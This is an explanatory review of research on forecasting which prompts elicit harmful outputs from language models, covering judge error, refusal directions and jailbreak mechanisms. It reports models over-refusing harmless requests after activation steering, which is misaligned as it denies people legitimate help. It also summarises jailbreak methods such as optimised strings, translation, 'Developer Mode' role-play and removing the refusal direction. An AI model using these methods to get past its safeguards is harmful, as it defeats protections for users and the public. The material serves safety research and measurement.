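# Predicting which inputs will cause language models to produce harmful outputs

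## What is being predicted

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. A user gives it a prompt, and it returns an output, such as an answer, a summary or code. Developers train the models they release to decline certain requests, including those for help with fraud or making a weapon. This training usually works, but some prompts still produce harmful outputs, and nobody can list those prompts in advance.

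Preventing harmful outputs requires dealing with specific inputs, and a model's responses to these are hard to predict even when harm is not involved. In *Language Model Behavior*, Chang and Bergen (2023) reviewed more than 250 studies of models that had received no training for a specific task. They concluded that models of similar size and design have fairly consistent average scores on broad benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), but their responses to specific inputs vary.

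### One prompt, many outputs

A model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, passes the lists through a stack of layers, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software then picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole output. A prompt therefore fixes a probability distribution over outputs, and a user sees one draw from it. The software can always take the most probable token ("greedy" selection) or draw at random, with a setting called temperature that controls how often less probable tokens come up.

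Random sampling can determine whether a model's answer is safe. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) includes two responses from Llama-3.1-8B to the same request for help with forging an identity document. One is a two-sentence refusal. The other warns that forgery is illegal and then begins listing steps.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how common such reversals are. He sent 876 harmful requests to four fairly small models, twenty times each at four temperatures, and had another model label every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18 to 28 per cent of the requests. Even with greedy selection, it changed for 5 to 12 per cent, which Larsen attributes to small rounding differences in the hardware and to inconsistent labelling.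 Some of the changes were only between refusals and partial answers. When partial answers are counted as refusals, the average share of requests whose label changed falls from 24.9 to 11.4 per cent. Requests for copyrighted text had the least stable labels, and people might also disagree about what counts as harm in those cases.

Developers shape the distribution in stages. They first train the model on very large amounts of text, then on written examples of good answers, and often on predictions of which answers people prefer. The later stages are called safety training when the examples and preferences favour declining harmful requests. Safety training makes refusals, which are replies that decline to carry out the request, more probable, but it can leave a harmful output improbable rather than impossible.

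A jailbreak is a prompt that a person writes, or a program optimises, to get a harmful output from a model with safety training. Some jailbreaks read like ordinary prose, while others contain strings of characters that people are very unlikely to type in normal use. Red-teaming is the deliberate search for prompts that make a model fail. Red-teamers usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts with a given method that yield a harmful output.

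Researchers who have access to the model itself, not just its answers, can also study its activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. They can train a small classifier, called a probe, on these activations to predict some property of the prompt or the output, such as whether the model will refuse. Researchers can also change activations, and in many models they have found a "refusal direction" along which they can shift activations to cause or prevent refusals.

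### Elicitation probability

Since one prompt can produce both safe and harmful outputs, "does this prompt fail?" has no yes-or-no answer in general. It has a probability:

p(x) = P(judge labels the output harmful | prompt x)

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this the elicitation probability of the prompt x in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, and Angell and colleagues call it query risk. It is approximately the share of outputs that the judge labels harmful when the same prompt is sent to the same model many thousands of times with the same settings. A prompt with p(x) = 0.02 produces a harmful output about once in fifty tries, so a tester who tries it once will probably see a refusal and record the prompt as safe.

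Two prompts that both drew a refusal on a single try may differ in p(x) by a factor of a thousand, a difference that a pass-or-fail test does not record. The value of p(x) depends on the model and its configuration as well as the prompt, so changing the temperature or the operator's system prompt can change it.

### Judges and their errors

A prompt's elicitation probability can also change when the judge changes. Reading outputs by hand is slow, so researchers usually use another language model as the judge. Angell and colleagues used the StrongREJECT judge, which grades outputs on a five-point scale from 0 to 1, and counted a score of 0.75 or more as harmful. The forgery answer scored exactly 0.75, so with a threshold of 1 it would have counted as safe, and the prompt's elicitation probability would have been lower for the same model.

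Other studies use cruder proxies. For requests about dangerous chemicals, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one particular sentence, the probability of a telling keyword within that sentence, and the probability that the keyword appeared anywhere in a sampled output. These measures give different numbers for the same prompt. A simpler method is to check whether the output opens with a stock refusal phrase. *SoK* (2025), a survey of prompt attacks and defences, argues that such checks measure format, because they count harmless non-refusals as successes and miss harmful answers that begin with a disclaimer. The survey also reports that verdicts can depend heavily on what the judge reads. For one attack, the HarmBench judge's verdicts on the same saved outputs shifted by 71 to 87 percentage points when it received the original request instead of the disguised one.

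Two judges with the same instructions can also disagree. Larsen had both Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku label 35,005 outputs. The Llama judge labelled 1,955 as full compliance and the Claude judge 2,915. They gave the same label 89.1 per cent of the time, but mostly on plain refusals. Of the 3,453 outputs that at least one judge labelled as full compliance, both gave 1,417 that label.

Automated judges look even worse when compared with people. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), human raters checked 6,642 outputs that the StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful, drawn from five attack methods and four models. They rated 1,437 of them harmful, about 22 per cent (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless). Four other automated judges did little better than chance on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs. In one comparison, the attack with the highest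 reported success rate had the lowest once the researchers corrected for false alarms. That attack samples up to 10,000 outputs per request, so the judge has many chances to flag a harmless one. Because the raters saw only flagged outputs, the study doesn't measure how many harmful outputs the judge missed. Judges would presumably also do better on ordinary answers, where clear refusals are common.

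Language models used as judges can also undercount harmful answers. In *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (Atil, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), students rated three small models' answers to 984 prompts from an existing collection of conversations. They found 49 to 61 per cent of the answers harmful, depending on the model. Three large models given the same task found fewer harmful answers, and the closest match was 56 per cent against the students' 61. Many of those answers were offensive or biased, which is harder to agree on than whether a model has followed a forbidden instruction.

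Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, separate the judge from the criterion it stands in for and write down what its errors do:

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true rate of harmful outputs, TPR (the true positive rate) is the share of harmful outputs that the judge catches, and FPR (the false positive rate) is the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags. In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 0.5, and the judge is 80 per cent accurate on each. The measured rate is 0.46 for the first system and 0.60 for the second. It follows that the judge catches 76 per cent of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 16 per cent of harmless ones on the first system, compared with 90 and 30 per cent on the second. The difference between the measured rates comes entirely from the judge.

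If someone knows the error rates, the distortion is reversible. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it by solving the equation above for α:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the system that measured 0.60, this gives (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.50, as it should. The error rates have to come from outputs that people have labelled. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. The denominator is small when the judge performs near chance. Error rates also vary with the model and the attack, so a correction worked out for one model may be wrong for another.

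The judge's errors distort measurements of rare failures the most. If a prompt's true rate of harmful outputs is one in a million and the judge wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless outputs, the measured rate will be about one in a thousand. That is a thousand times too high, and sampling more outputs won't correct it.

### Four different questions

"Can we predict which inputs will fail?" may mean at least four things, and they call for different evidence.

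Whether a particular prompt will fail is a question about p(x) for a single x. Repeated sampling answers it directly. A predictor that uses the prompt's wording or the model's activations can answer it with less computation, provided it has been tested on prompts it was not trained on. Wording alone carries some information. Larsen fitted a simple classifier to eight surface features, including the number of words and the number of alarming terms, to identify prompts whose labels were unstable, which is not quite the same as predicting harm. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.73, meaning that it ranked a random unstable prompt above a random stable one 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

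A company about to release a model may care more about how often its users' prompts will fail than about any single prompt. This rate is the average of p(x) over a prompt distribution, the population from which the prompts come. To estimate it, a tester needs a random sample from that population and a judge with known error rates, but doesn't need to know which prompts will fail. The sample is often the main problem. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities in a published test set and found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one. Seven were borderline and two were harmless, so a high failure rate on such prompts is weak evidence that a model produces harmful outputs.

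For a severe harm, the average may not matter, because one reliable jailbreak is enough. The relevant measure is then the worst-prompt risk, the highest elicitation probability p(x) among n prompts. It can only rise as n grows, so a test on a thousand prompts understates the risk among a hundred million. Estimating it requires accurate values of p(x) for many prompts, including very small values, and an assumption about how the extremes continue beyond the tested range. Jones and colleagues make forecasts of this kind.

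Trying many prompts once is different from trying one prompt many times, and published success rates sometimes mix the two. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a comparison by Huang and colleagues, who reported 89 per cent success for their own method and 31 per cent for an older one. The new method had 392 attempts at each request, while the older one had one. With 392 attempts, a prompt that produces a harmful output 1 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance of producing at least one.

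Finally, a prediction can be about which unforeseen kinds of prompt will cause harmful outputs. Sampling cannot show this, because the test population contains no prompts of a kind that nobody has thought of. The most convincing evidence would be a written prediction that a new kind of prompt will cause harmful outputs, made before anyone had tried it and then tested. A weaker substitute is to leave one kind of jailbreak out of a predictor's training data and then test the predictor on this "held-out" attack. Red-teaming can find new kinds, and Chouldechova and colleagues accept it as a source of existence proofs, but an unsuccessful search does not prove that there are none to find.

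### A million prompts a day

A small calculation shows how far apart the answers can be. Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day, each with an elicitation probability of one in a million, and returns one output to each. The expected number of harmful outputs per day is 1,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1. The chance of at least one, if the draws are independent, is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.63

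When the expected number of harmful outputs per day is 1, about 37 per cent of days have none, another 37 per cent have exactly one, and the remaining 26 per cent have two or more. In a footnote, Angell and colleagues treat the expected number and the chance of at least one as equal, which is a good approximation when the expected number is small. With 10,000 prompts a day, the two figures would be 0.01 and 0.00995. The approximation fails at an expected number of 1, where the chance of at least one is about 63 per cent.

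Suppose instead that one of the day's million prompts always elicits a harmful output and the others never do. The expected number of harmful outputs is still 1 and the average elicitation probability is still one in a million, but a harmful output is now certain every day, and the worst-prompt risk has risen from one in a million to 1. The remedy also changes, because the developer now has a single prompt to find, whereas in the original case no prompt stands out.

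### Before, during and after

Prediction, in the strict sense, happens before the model runs on the prompt. It may use the prompt's text, the model's record on other prompts and anything known about how the model works. Detection happens while the model runs. A filter that reads the answer as it appears is a detector, and so is a probe on the activations, even though a probe can flag a problem before the first word of the answer. Detection may be all an operator needs to block an output, but it does not produce a list of failing prompts, because somebody has to supply each prompt first.

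Researchers explain a failure after it happens, when they have the prompt and its output and can look for the cause. Even a correct explanation may not let them predict the next failure. The two answers about forged documents came from the same prompt, so no feature of the prompt can explain why only one was a refusal. Such a feature can, however, explain why p(x) is high or low.

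## How models represent harm and refusal

Researchers can examine a model's activations to find out why some prompts have a higher elicitation probability than others. The activations form a list of several thousand numbers for each token at each layer. Each layer has two parts that add to these lists. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's numbers separately. Each list can be treated as a point in space, so researchers can check whether the points for refused and accepted prompts lie in different places.

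### The refusal direction

The usual way to find a refusal direction is to run a model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, average the activations in each set, and subtract:

r = (1/n) Σ a(harmful prompt) − (1/m) Σ a(harmless prompt)

Here a(prompt) is the activation at one chosen layer and token position, and n and m are the numbers of harmful and harmless prompts.

Suppose a model represented each token with only two numbers. Two harmful prompts have the activations (4, 7) and (6, 5), which average (5, 6). Two harmless prompts have (1, 3) and (3, 1), which average (2, 2). Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives r = (3, 4). Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and dividing by 5 gives (0.6, 0.8), the same direction with length 1. A prompt's score along this direction is 0.6 times its first number plus 0.8 times its second. The harmful prompts score 8.0 and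 7.6, and the harmless ones score 3.0 and 2.6.

So far this is only a correlation, so researchers change the activations to test whether the direction affects the model's output. Adding r to the harmless activation (1, 3) moves it to (4, 7), the activation of the first harmful prompt. Removing the direction from the activations sets the score to zero for every prompt.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that controls refusal in each of 13 open chat models from five families. The models had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. Using 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, the researchers calculated candidate directions for every layer at several token positions after the request. They then used 32 more requests of each kind to choose one direction per model, looking for one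 that prevented refusals when removed, caused refusals when added, and otherwise changed the model's behaviour as little as possible.

Before any change, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests from a public test set. Removing the direction made them refuse far less often and give unsafe answers, while adding it made them refuse harmless requests too. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous". Removing the direction barely affected most models' scores on tests of knowledge and arithmetic, so the drop in refusals was not simply due to a general loss of ability.

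Removing the direction worked less well on Llama-2 when the model had its default system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's request. Arditi and colleagues tried 159 harmful requests with and without each model's system prompt. With the direction removed, Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9 per cent of the requests without its system prompt, but only 22.6 per cent with it. For Llama-2 70B the figures were 62.9 and 4.4 per cent. Llama-2's prompt includes safety guidelines. The system prompt made little difference to Qwen 7B, which gave harmful answers to 74.8 per cent of the requests without it and 79.2 per cent with it. Llama-2 can apparently still refuse in some way that does not depend on the direction.

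Arditi and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof and say their method of finding the direction is probably not the best. They also leave open what the direction represents. The models refused nearly all the harmful requests and hardly any of the harmless ones, so the subtraction can't separate "this is harmful" from "I should refuse".

More than one direction may control refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that refusal depends on "concept cones" with several dimensions, according to Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) in *Minionese*. A cone contains every direction made by adding positive amounts of a few basic directions. In the two-number example, the cone generated by (1, 0) and (0, 1) contains every direction between them, including (0.6, 0.8). If refusal works like this, subtracting averages finds one of many directions that mediate it, and another set of prompts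 might give a different one. Removing just one direction could still have a large effect, because it also changes the scores along all the others that are not at right angles to it.

### Representing harm without refusing

Chat software puts a user's request into a template, which adds a few marker tokens between the request and the model's reply. Arditi and colleagues took their activations from these tokens. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the last token of the request with the last token of the template. Attention makes the whole request available at both.

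They began by leaving out the template tokens after the request. Refusals of harmful requests fell in all three models they studied:

| Model | Refused with the template tokens | Refused without them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 100.0% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3 Instruct 8B | 96.0% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2 Instruct 7B | 98.0% | 81.3% |

This suggests that refusal partly forms while the model processes the template. However, a prompt without the template ending is also unlike the prompts used in training, which might weaken refusal for other reasons.

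The activations give better evidence, and the informative cases are the model's mistakes, where it answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. Zhao and colleagues averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused and, separately, for harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which average was closer to the activations for the mistakes. At the end of the request, the activations mostly grouped by harm, so a harmful request that the model answered was close to the harmful requests that it refused. At the end of the template, they grouped by refusal, so the same request was close to the harmless requests that the model answered.

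Subtracting averages at each position gives two directions, one for harmfulness and one for refusal. Zhao and colleagues compared them using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite ways. In Llama 2, the similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1, while the activations of refused requests had an average similarity of 0.57 with the refusal direction.

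Both directions can cause refusals. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction at the most effective layer made the model refuse 94 per cent of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse all of them. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models. To separate the two effects, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No", so that the correct answer for a harmful request was "Certainly".

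The model normally answered "No" for a harmless request. Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change this to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not. For a harmful request, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. The refusal direction therefore seems to make negative replies more likely without changing how the model classifies the request. This helps answer the question that Arditi and colleagues left open, at least for three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

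The distinction between harmfulness and refusal also helps explain how jailbreaks work. Zhao and colleagues found that optimised strings of characters and elaborate prompt templates mostly reduced the refusal signal, while the harmfulness signal sometimes stayed high. But in some cases persuasive rewording lowered the harmfulness signal as well.

Arditi and colleagues had already studied one optimised string in Qwen 1.8B, using 128 harmful requests. When they added the string to the requests, the activations' similarity to the refusal direction fell to about the level seen with harmless requests, while random strings of the same length had little effect. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction also shifted their attention from the harmful request to the added string. Arditi and colleagues contrasted these results with Zou and colleagues' earlier finding that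 such strings barely changed a representation of harmfulness. Both findings can be correct if models represent harm and refusal separately.

Further training can also weaken refusal while hardly changing the harmfulness signal. Zhao and colleagues trained a model on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The model began to accept other harmful requests, but the harmfulness scores of those requests hardly changed. The researchers also used these scores to flag harmful requests, as a probe would.

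### When the refusal signal is too weak

Translation can also separate the two signals, because it changes the words of a request but not, in principle, the harm. Ifebi and colleagues translated 385 harmful requests and a harmless counterpart of each into 17 languages besides English, and grouped the languages by how much training text each has. With plain translation, Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse about 8 per cent of harmful requests in the group with the most text, which includes English and Spanish, but over 70 per cent in the two groups with the least. These figures include every non-refusal, whether or not the response was harmful.

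Ifebi and colleagues describe refusal as a threshold process, in which the model refuses when a prompt's score along the refusal direction is high enough. A prompt can therefore be clearly different from harmless ones without triggering a refusal. Suppose the threshold in the earlier example is 5, and a harmful request in another language has the activation (8, 0). This activation is about 6.3 from the harmless average, farther than the harmful average of (5, 6) is. But its score is 0.6 × 8 + 0.8 × 0 = 4.8, so the model answers the request.

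Ifebi and colleagues trained probes to tell harmful from harmless prompts. In all language groups except the one with the least training text, the probes reached an AUC of at least 0.85 from the early layers onward, even in languages where refusals were rare. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that the main problem in those languages is that the harm signal does not reach the refusal threshold. In Yoruba and Zulu, the probes were close to chance in the late layers, so the harm signal seems to be weak or missing.

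High probe accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Each pair of prompts differed by only a few words, and the probes may have learned to recognise those words rather than harm in general. The experiment by Zhao and colleagues is stronger evidence that the model uses the information, because they changed the signal and observed a different answer.

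### The effect of answer format

The answer format a prompt asks for can also weaken the refusal signal. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues studied this in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) using WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge with 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They made an open-ended version of each item by removing the four options and rewording the question where necessary. Llama-3.1-8B answered each open-ended question ten times at temperature 0.7.

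The model refused some open-ended questions most of the time but almost never refused the multiple-choice versions. It chose the correct letter about as often for the questions it usually refused as for those it never refused. A high multiple-choice score therefore shows what the model knows but is little help in predicting whether it would refuse to provide the information in a normal conversation.

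Activations at layer 11 showed a corresponding difference. For questions the model usually refused, the open-ended versions had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction. The multiple-choice versions had about 0.035, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. Even the open-ended figure is well below the 0.34 that Epifantsev and colleagues measured for a reference set of harmful prompts.

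The researchers also estimated which token the model would favour if it stopped at each layer. With open-ended questions, the probability of a refusal rose gradually from around layer 11. With multiple-choice questions, the probability of the correct letter jumped between layers 15 and 18, while that of a refusal stayed near zero. The instruction to answer with a letter triggered this pattern.

To test whether choosing a letter suppresses refusal, Epifantsev and colleagues disabled the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters. On questions that the model usually refused in open-ended form, the probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the probability of a token that typically begins a refusal rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads in the same layers changed little. So these heads seem to suppress refusal, but they explain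 only part of the effect, because refusal was still improbable without them. The results for Qwen3-8B were similar but weaker, and some came from only 27 or 40 refused questions.

### Where harmful answers come from

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for the parameters that enable a model to write a harmful answer when it does not refuse. They estimated how much each parameter contributed to harmful answers, excluded those that also mattered for ordinary tasks, and disabled the remaining parameters that contributed most. The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

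Disabling roughly 0.0005 to 0.001 per cent of a model's parameters (40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion) made harmful answers much rarer under most jailbreaks. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen parameters of similar magnitude had almost no effect. The reduction varied by jailbreak and model. Average harmfulness scores fell by more than 99 per cent for a jailbreak that combines translation with role-play. For one that fills the prompt with examples of harmful conversations, they fell by 93 and 95 per cent in the Qwen models but by only 44 per cent in Llama.

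Different kinds of harm seem to share the mechanism. Orgad and colleagues chose parameters using only malware requests, and disabling those parameters also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. They excluded requests that belonged to both the category used to choose the parameters and the category being tested. But Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varied between categories of risk. These results are compatible because a model could represent different harmful requests differently and still use some of the same parameters to answer them.

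Safety training appears to make this mechanism more distinct. Orgad and colleagues repeated the experiment on published versions of OLMo-3-7B from successive stages of training. They first disabled refusal so that it could not explain the results. While limiting the loss on a test of factual knowledge to 10 percentage points, they could reduce harmfulness scores by 38.5 per cent in the version trained on written examples, and by 94.1 per cent after further training on preferences between answers. The stages also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not show that preference training caused the difference.

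The altered models could still explain why a request was harmful, and further training on harmful examples largely restored their ability to answer. The alteration had therefore disrupted how the models produced harmful answers without erasing most of the knowledge behind them. But the altered Llama also labelled 32 per cent of harmless requests as harmful, up from 2 per cent, and refused 70 per cent of harmless questions about personal finance, up from 2.3 per cent.

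Refusal may also be less separate from the recognition of harm than Zhao and colleagues suggest. When Orgad and colleagues disabled refusal in Qwen2.5-14B, the model's detection of harmful requests fell from 99 per cent to 18 per cent with one method and to 63 per cent with another. Its explanations also became odd, such as an objection to a request about pirating software because "pirate software" might mean games about pirates. The first method disabled about 2,600 times as many parameters as the second, so some of these effects may come from general damage to the model.

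The 2026 studies disagree most about where models represent harm and refusal. Orgad and colleagues tested whether they could reproduce their results by disabling parameters in only some of the layers. For refusal, five to seven consecutive layers were enough. These layers made up 11 to 16 per cent of each model and lay around the middle or somewhat later. This fits the results for Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, in which the refusal direction had its clearest effects around layer 11 of 32. Harmful answers depended on parameters across much more of the model. In both Qwen models, disabling parameters in any continuous range covering half the layers did not produce the full effect.

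Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, instead place harmful generation in the late layers and a gate for refusal in the last one. They used pairs of prompts that differ in a few words, such as requests for a tutorial on making a bomb and on making a book. They ran a model on both, then ran the harmful prompt again with the activations of one component replaced by those from the harmless run. They measured the component's "indirect effect" as

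indirect effect = D(harmful, harmless) − D(harmful with replacement, harmless)

D is the sum of the differences between two runs in the probability of each possible next token. If the replacement reduces D from 1.2 to 0.9, the indirect effect is 0.3, so the component accounts for some of the difference between the runs. In six open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, the effect was close to zero in the middle layers, positive in the late layers and negative in the last layer. It was larger in the MLPs than in attention.

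These measurements don't establish where harmful answers come from. They cover only the first token of the reply, whereas Orgad and colleagues judged whole answers. The models were also supposed to refuse the harmful prompts, so a component that makes the two runs differ may contribute to a refusal rather than to a harmful answer. It may even reflect only the change of topic between the two prompts. In the bomb and book example, replacing activations in layer 22 changed the most probable next token from "calor" to "shelter", and neither obviously starts a refusal or a tutorial. Repeating the experiment with pairs of harmless prompts would show how much of the effect is related to harm.

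Orgad and colleagues therefore provide better evidence on this question, although they claim only that the parameters they found are necessary for harmful answers, not that these parameters are the whole mechanism. The difference in model size might also matter, since they could not separate harmful generation from ordinary abilities at all in a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters.

### Evidence from larger models

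All these experiments need access to a model's activations or parameters, so the researchers used open models. Most had fewer than 10 billion parameters and were far smaller than the strongest current systems. Arditi and colleagues studied the largest, which had 72 billion, in 2024. They found a refusal direction in models across a fortyfold range of sizes, which is some reason to expect one in larger models. But they warn that their results may not apply to leading proprietary models.

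Other findings do change with model size. Orgad and colleagues could separate harmful generation from ordinary abilities in the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, but doing so considerably impaired those abilities. The separation was cleanest at 14 and 32 billion parameters. If the trend continues, the mechanism would be easier to isolate in larger models, though four sizes from one family are weak grounds for extrapolation. Many newer models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. In those models, the decision to refuse may come later than the template tokens, where most of these studies looked for it.

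## Why an account of refusal does not identify the prompts that defeat it

Suppose the threshold account of refusal were correct, and a model refused exactly when a prompt's score along one known direction was high enough. Anyone with access to the model could check a particular prompt by running the model on it and calculating the score. Listing all the prompts that avoid refusal would instead require working backwards from scores to texts.

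### From activations to text

Let a(x) be the activation that a prompt x produces, r the refusal direction and t the threshold. On the threshold account, the model answers when

r · a(x) < t

where r · a(x) is the prompt's score. In the earlier two-number example, with its threshold of 5, the activation (8, 0) scores 4.8 and (2, 4) scores 4.4, so the model answers in both cases. All the activations below the threshold lie on one side of a straight line, which makes them easy to describe.

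The texts that produce those activations are much harder to describe. The point (2, 4) doesn't show which text would lead to it, or whether any text would. A small change in wording may barely change the score, or may move it across the threshold. The refusal direction summarises the result of the model's calculations, but doesn't describe how a text leads to that result.

Nobody could try every text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible prompts of 20 tokens is

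100,000^20 = (10^5)^20 = 10^100

Checking all 10^100 twenty-token prompts at a billion per second would take 10^91 seconds, which is more than 10^73 times the age of the universe. Twenty tokens is about fifteen English words, and many jailbreaks are far longer. Most of these prompts are gibberish, but a tester can't leave them out, because some optimised jailbreaks contain gibberish too.

A set can be too large to search and still have a simple rule for membership. There are infinitely many even numbers, for example, but the last digit is enough to recognise one. A comparable rule about the text of prompts would identify the ones that defeat refusal without an exhaustive search. Programs that write optimised jailbreaks also avoid an exhaustive search, and many of them do so by using the model's calculations to decide which tokens to change. They find some of the prompts that defeat refusal,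 but they don't produce a rule that covers the rest.

Even a perfect rule for predicting refusal would not be enough to predict harmful outputs, because many prompts that score below the threshold are harmless, and a model that doesn't refuse a harmful request may still give a useless answer.

### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) try to explain why particular jailbreaks succeed. They argue that a single account of all jailbreaks can miss the cause of any one of them, because different strategies may strengthen or weaken different signals, and a strategy that works for requests about violence may not work for requests about cyberattacks. Their method, LOCA, starts with a harmful request that a model refuses and a jailbreak version that it answers. It then looks for the fewest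 changes to the jailbreak's activations that bring back the refusal.

LOCA makes these changes along directions from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into a large set of directions, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers label each direction by looking at the texts that activate it, so one label might be "requests to write code". For every token and every direction, LOCA estimates the effect of replacing the jailbreak's value with the value from the original request:

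estimated effect = slope × (original value − jailbreak value)

The slope measures how quickly the gap between the two prompts' first-token probabilities changes as the value rises. If the slope is −2 and the original value is 0.5 higher, the estimated effect is −1, so the replacement should narrow the gap. LOCA makes the most promising replacement, recalculates all the estimates and repeats the process up to 20 times.

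Kumar and Ahuja took their jailbreaks from a collection of 10,800 attempts using 35 methods. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of six to eight changes in the early layers restored refusal. Three other models needed an average of about nine to twelve, and in the largest, Gemma-3-27B, the changes worked well only from layer 36 onwards. Two earlier methods, which Kumar and Ahuja adapted to the task, mostly failed even after 20 changes.

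For these figures, Kumar and Ahuja compared only the first tokens, counting a refusal as restored when the reply began with the same token as the original refusal. This test is uninformative if the jailbroken reply already starts with that token, as happened in 10 per cent of the eligible Llama pairs. One such reply began by refusing and then complied. As a check, Kumar and Ahuja had a judge read complete answers to 50 of the Llama jailbreaks, and LOCA again did better than the other two methods.

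In one of their examples, the explanation is hard to trace back to the text of the prompt. The jailbreak told Llama to act in a "Developer Mode" and asked how to acquire firearms illegally. Llama refused again after two changes at layer 11, one that strengthened a direction active on harmful requests and one that weakened a direction active on requests to write code. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that the jailbreak worked partly by making the request resemble a harmless programming task.

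At layer 3, which is closer to the text, it took five changes, and they are much harder to interpret. They involved directions associated with generic text, newsletters and website cookies, and descriptions of chemical companies. The last change strengthened a direction associated with harmless questions, which should make refusal less likely. Kumar and Ahuja think they have probably misunderstood that direction.

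LOCA may also reveal less about individual words than it seems to. Kumar and Ahuja had to pair up tokens to transfer values between prompts of different lengths, and pairing them at random worked about as well as pairing them in order. They suggest that most tokens in the original request carry the same safety information. If so, LOCA can identify the signal that the jailbreak has lost without identifying which words removed it.

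LOCA needs a jailbreak that is already known to work, so it explains failures after they happen. Its explanations could still lead to predictions. If resembling a programming task weakened refusal in the firearms example, it might do the same for other requests. Researchers could test this on new prompts, but Kumar and Ahuja evaluated LOCA only on jailbreaks that had already succeeded.

### Whether jailbreaks share a mechanism

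A single mechanism behind many jailbreaks might be easier to turn into a general rule. In 2024, Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky found signs that different jailbreaks succeed by reducing how strongly the model represents a request as harmful. Kumar and Ahuja cite this study as an example of a general explanation.

Kumar and Ahuja also cite evidence against this. Zou and colleagues found in 2023 that the model still accurately represented the request as harmful in 90 per cent of successful jailbreaks. Kirch, Field and Casper found in 2025 that different strategies work through different mechanisms. Zhao and colleagues had mixed results, since only some of their jailbreaks weakened the harmfulness signal.

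These findings could be compatible if jailbreaks lower the refusal signal in different ways. But even if every jailbreak used the same mechanism, knowing that they all lower a certain score would not identify the failing prompts, because a rule for finding them would have to describe something their texts have in common. A shared mechanism would be more useful for detection, because an operator could monitor one signal, although probes trained on some kinds of jailbreak can fail on others.

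### Measures that require running the prompt

Some researchers have looked for internal measurements that distinguish successful jailbreaks from unsuccessful ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (Wagle, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) compares Llama-2-7B's internal computations on 30 pairs of prompts, each with one harmless prompt and one attack. It represents the computation for each prompt as a graph. The nodes are internal features similar to a sparse autoencoder's directions, and the links estimate how much one feature contributes to another.

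Three of their measures compare which features are active. One measures how much the two graphs differ overall, another counts the features that the attack suppresses, and another counts those that appear only with the attack. The fourth, "path rerouting", follows the strongest paths through the harmless prompt's graph. A path's weight is the product of the weights of its links, and the measure is the relative change in that weight:

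rerouting = |attack weight − harmless weight| / harmless weight

For example, a path with link weights of 0.5 and 0.4 has a weight of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If the attack reduces the second link to 0.1, the path's weight falls to 0.05, and the rerouting is 0.15 / 0.2 = 0.75. Wagle and colleagues averaged the rerouting over the 20 strongest paths.

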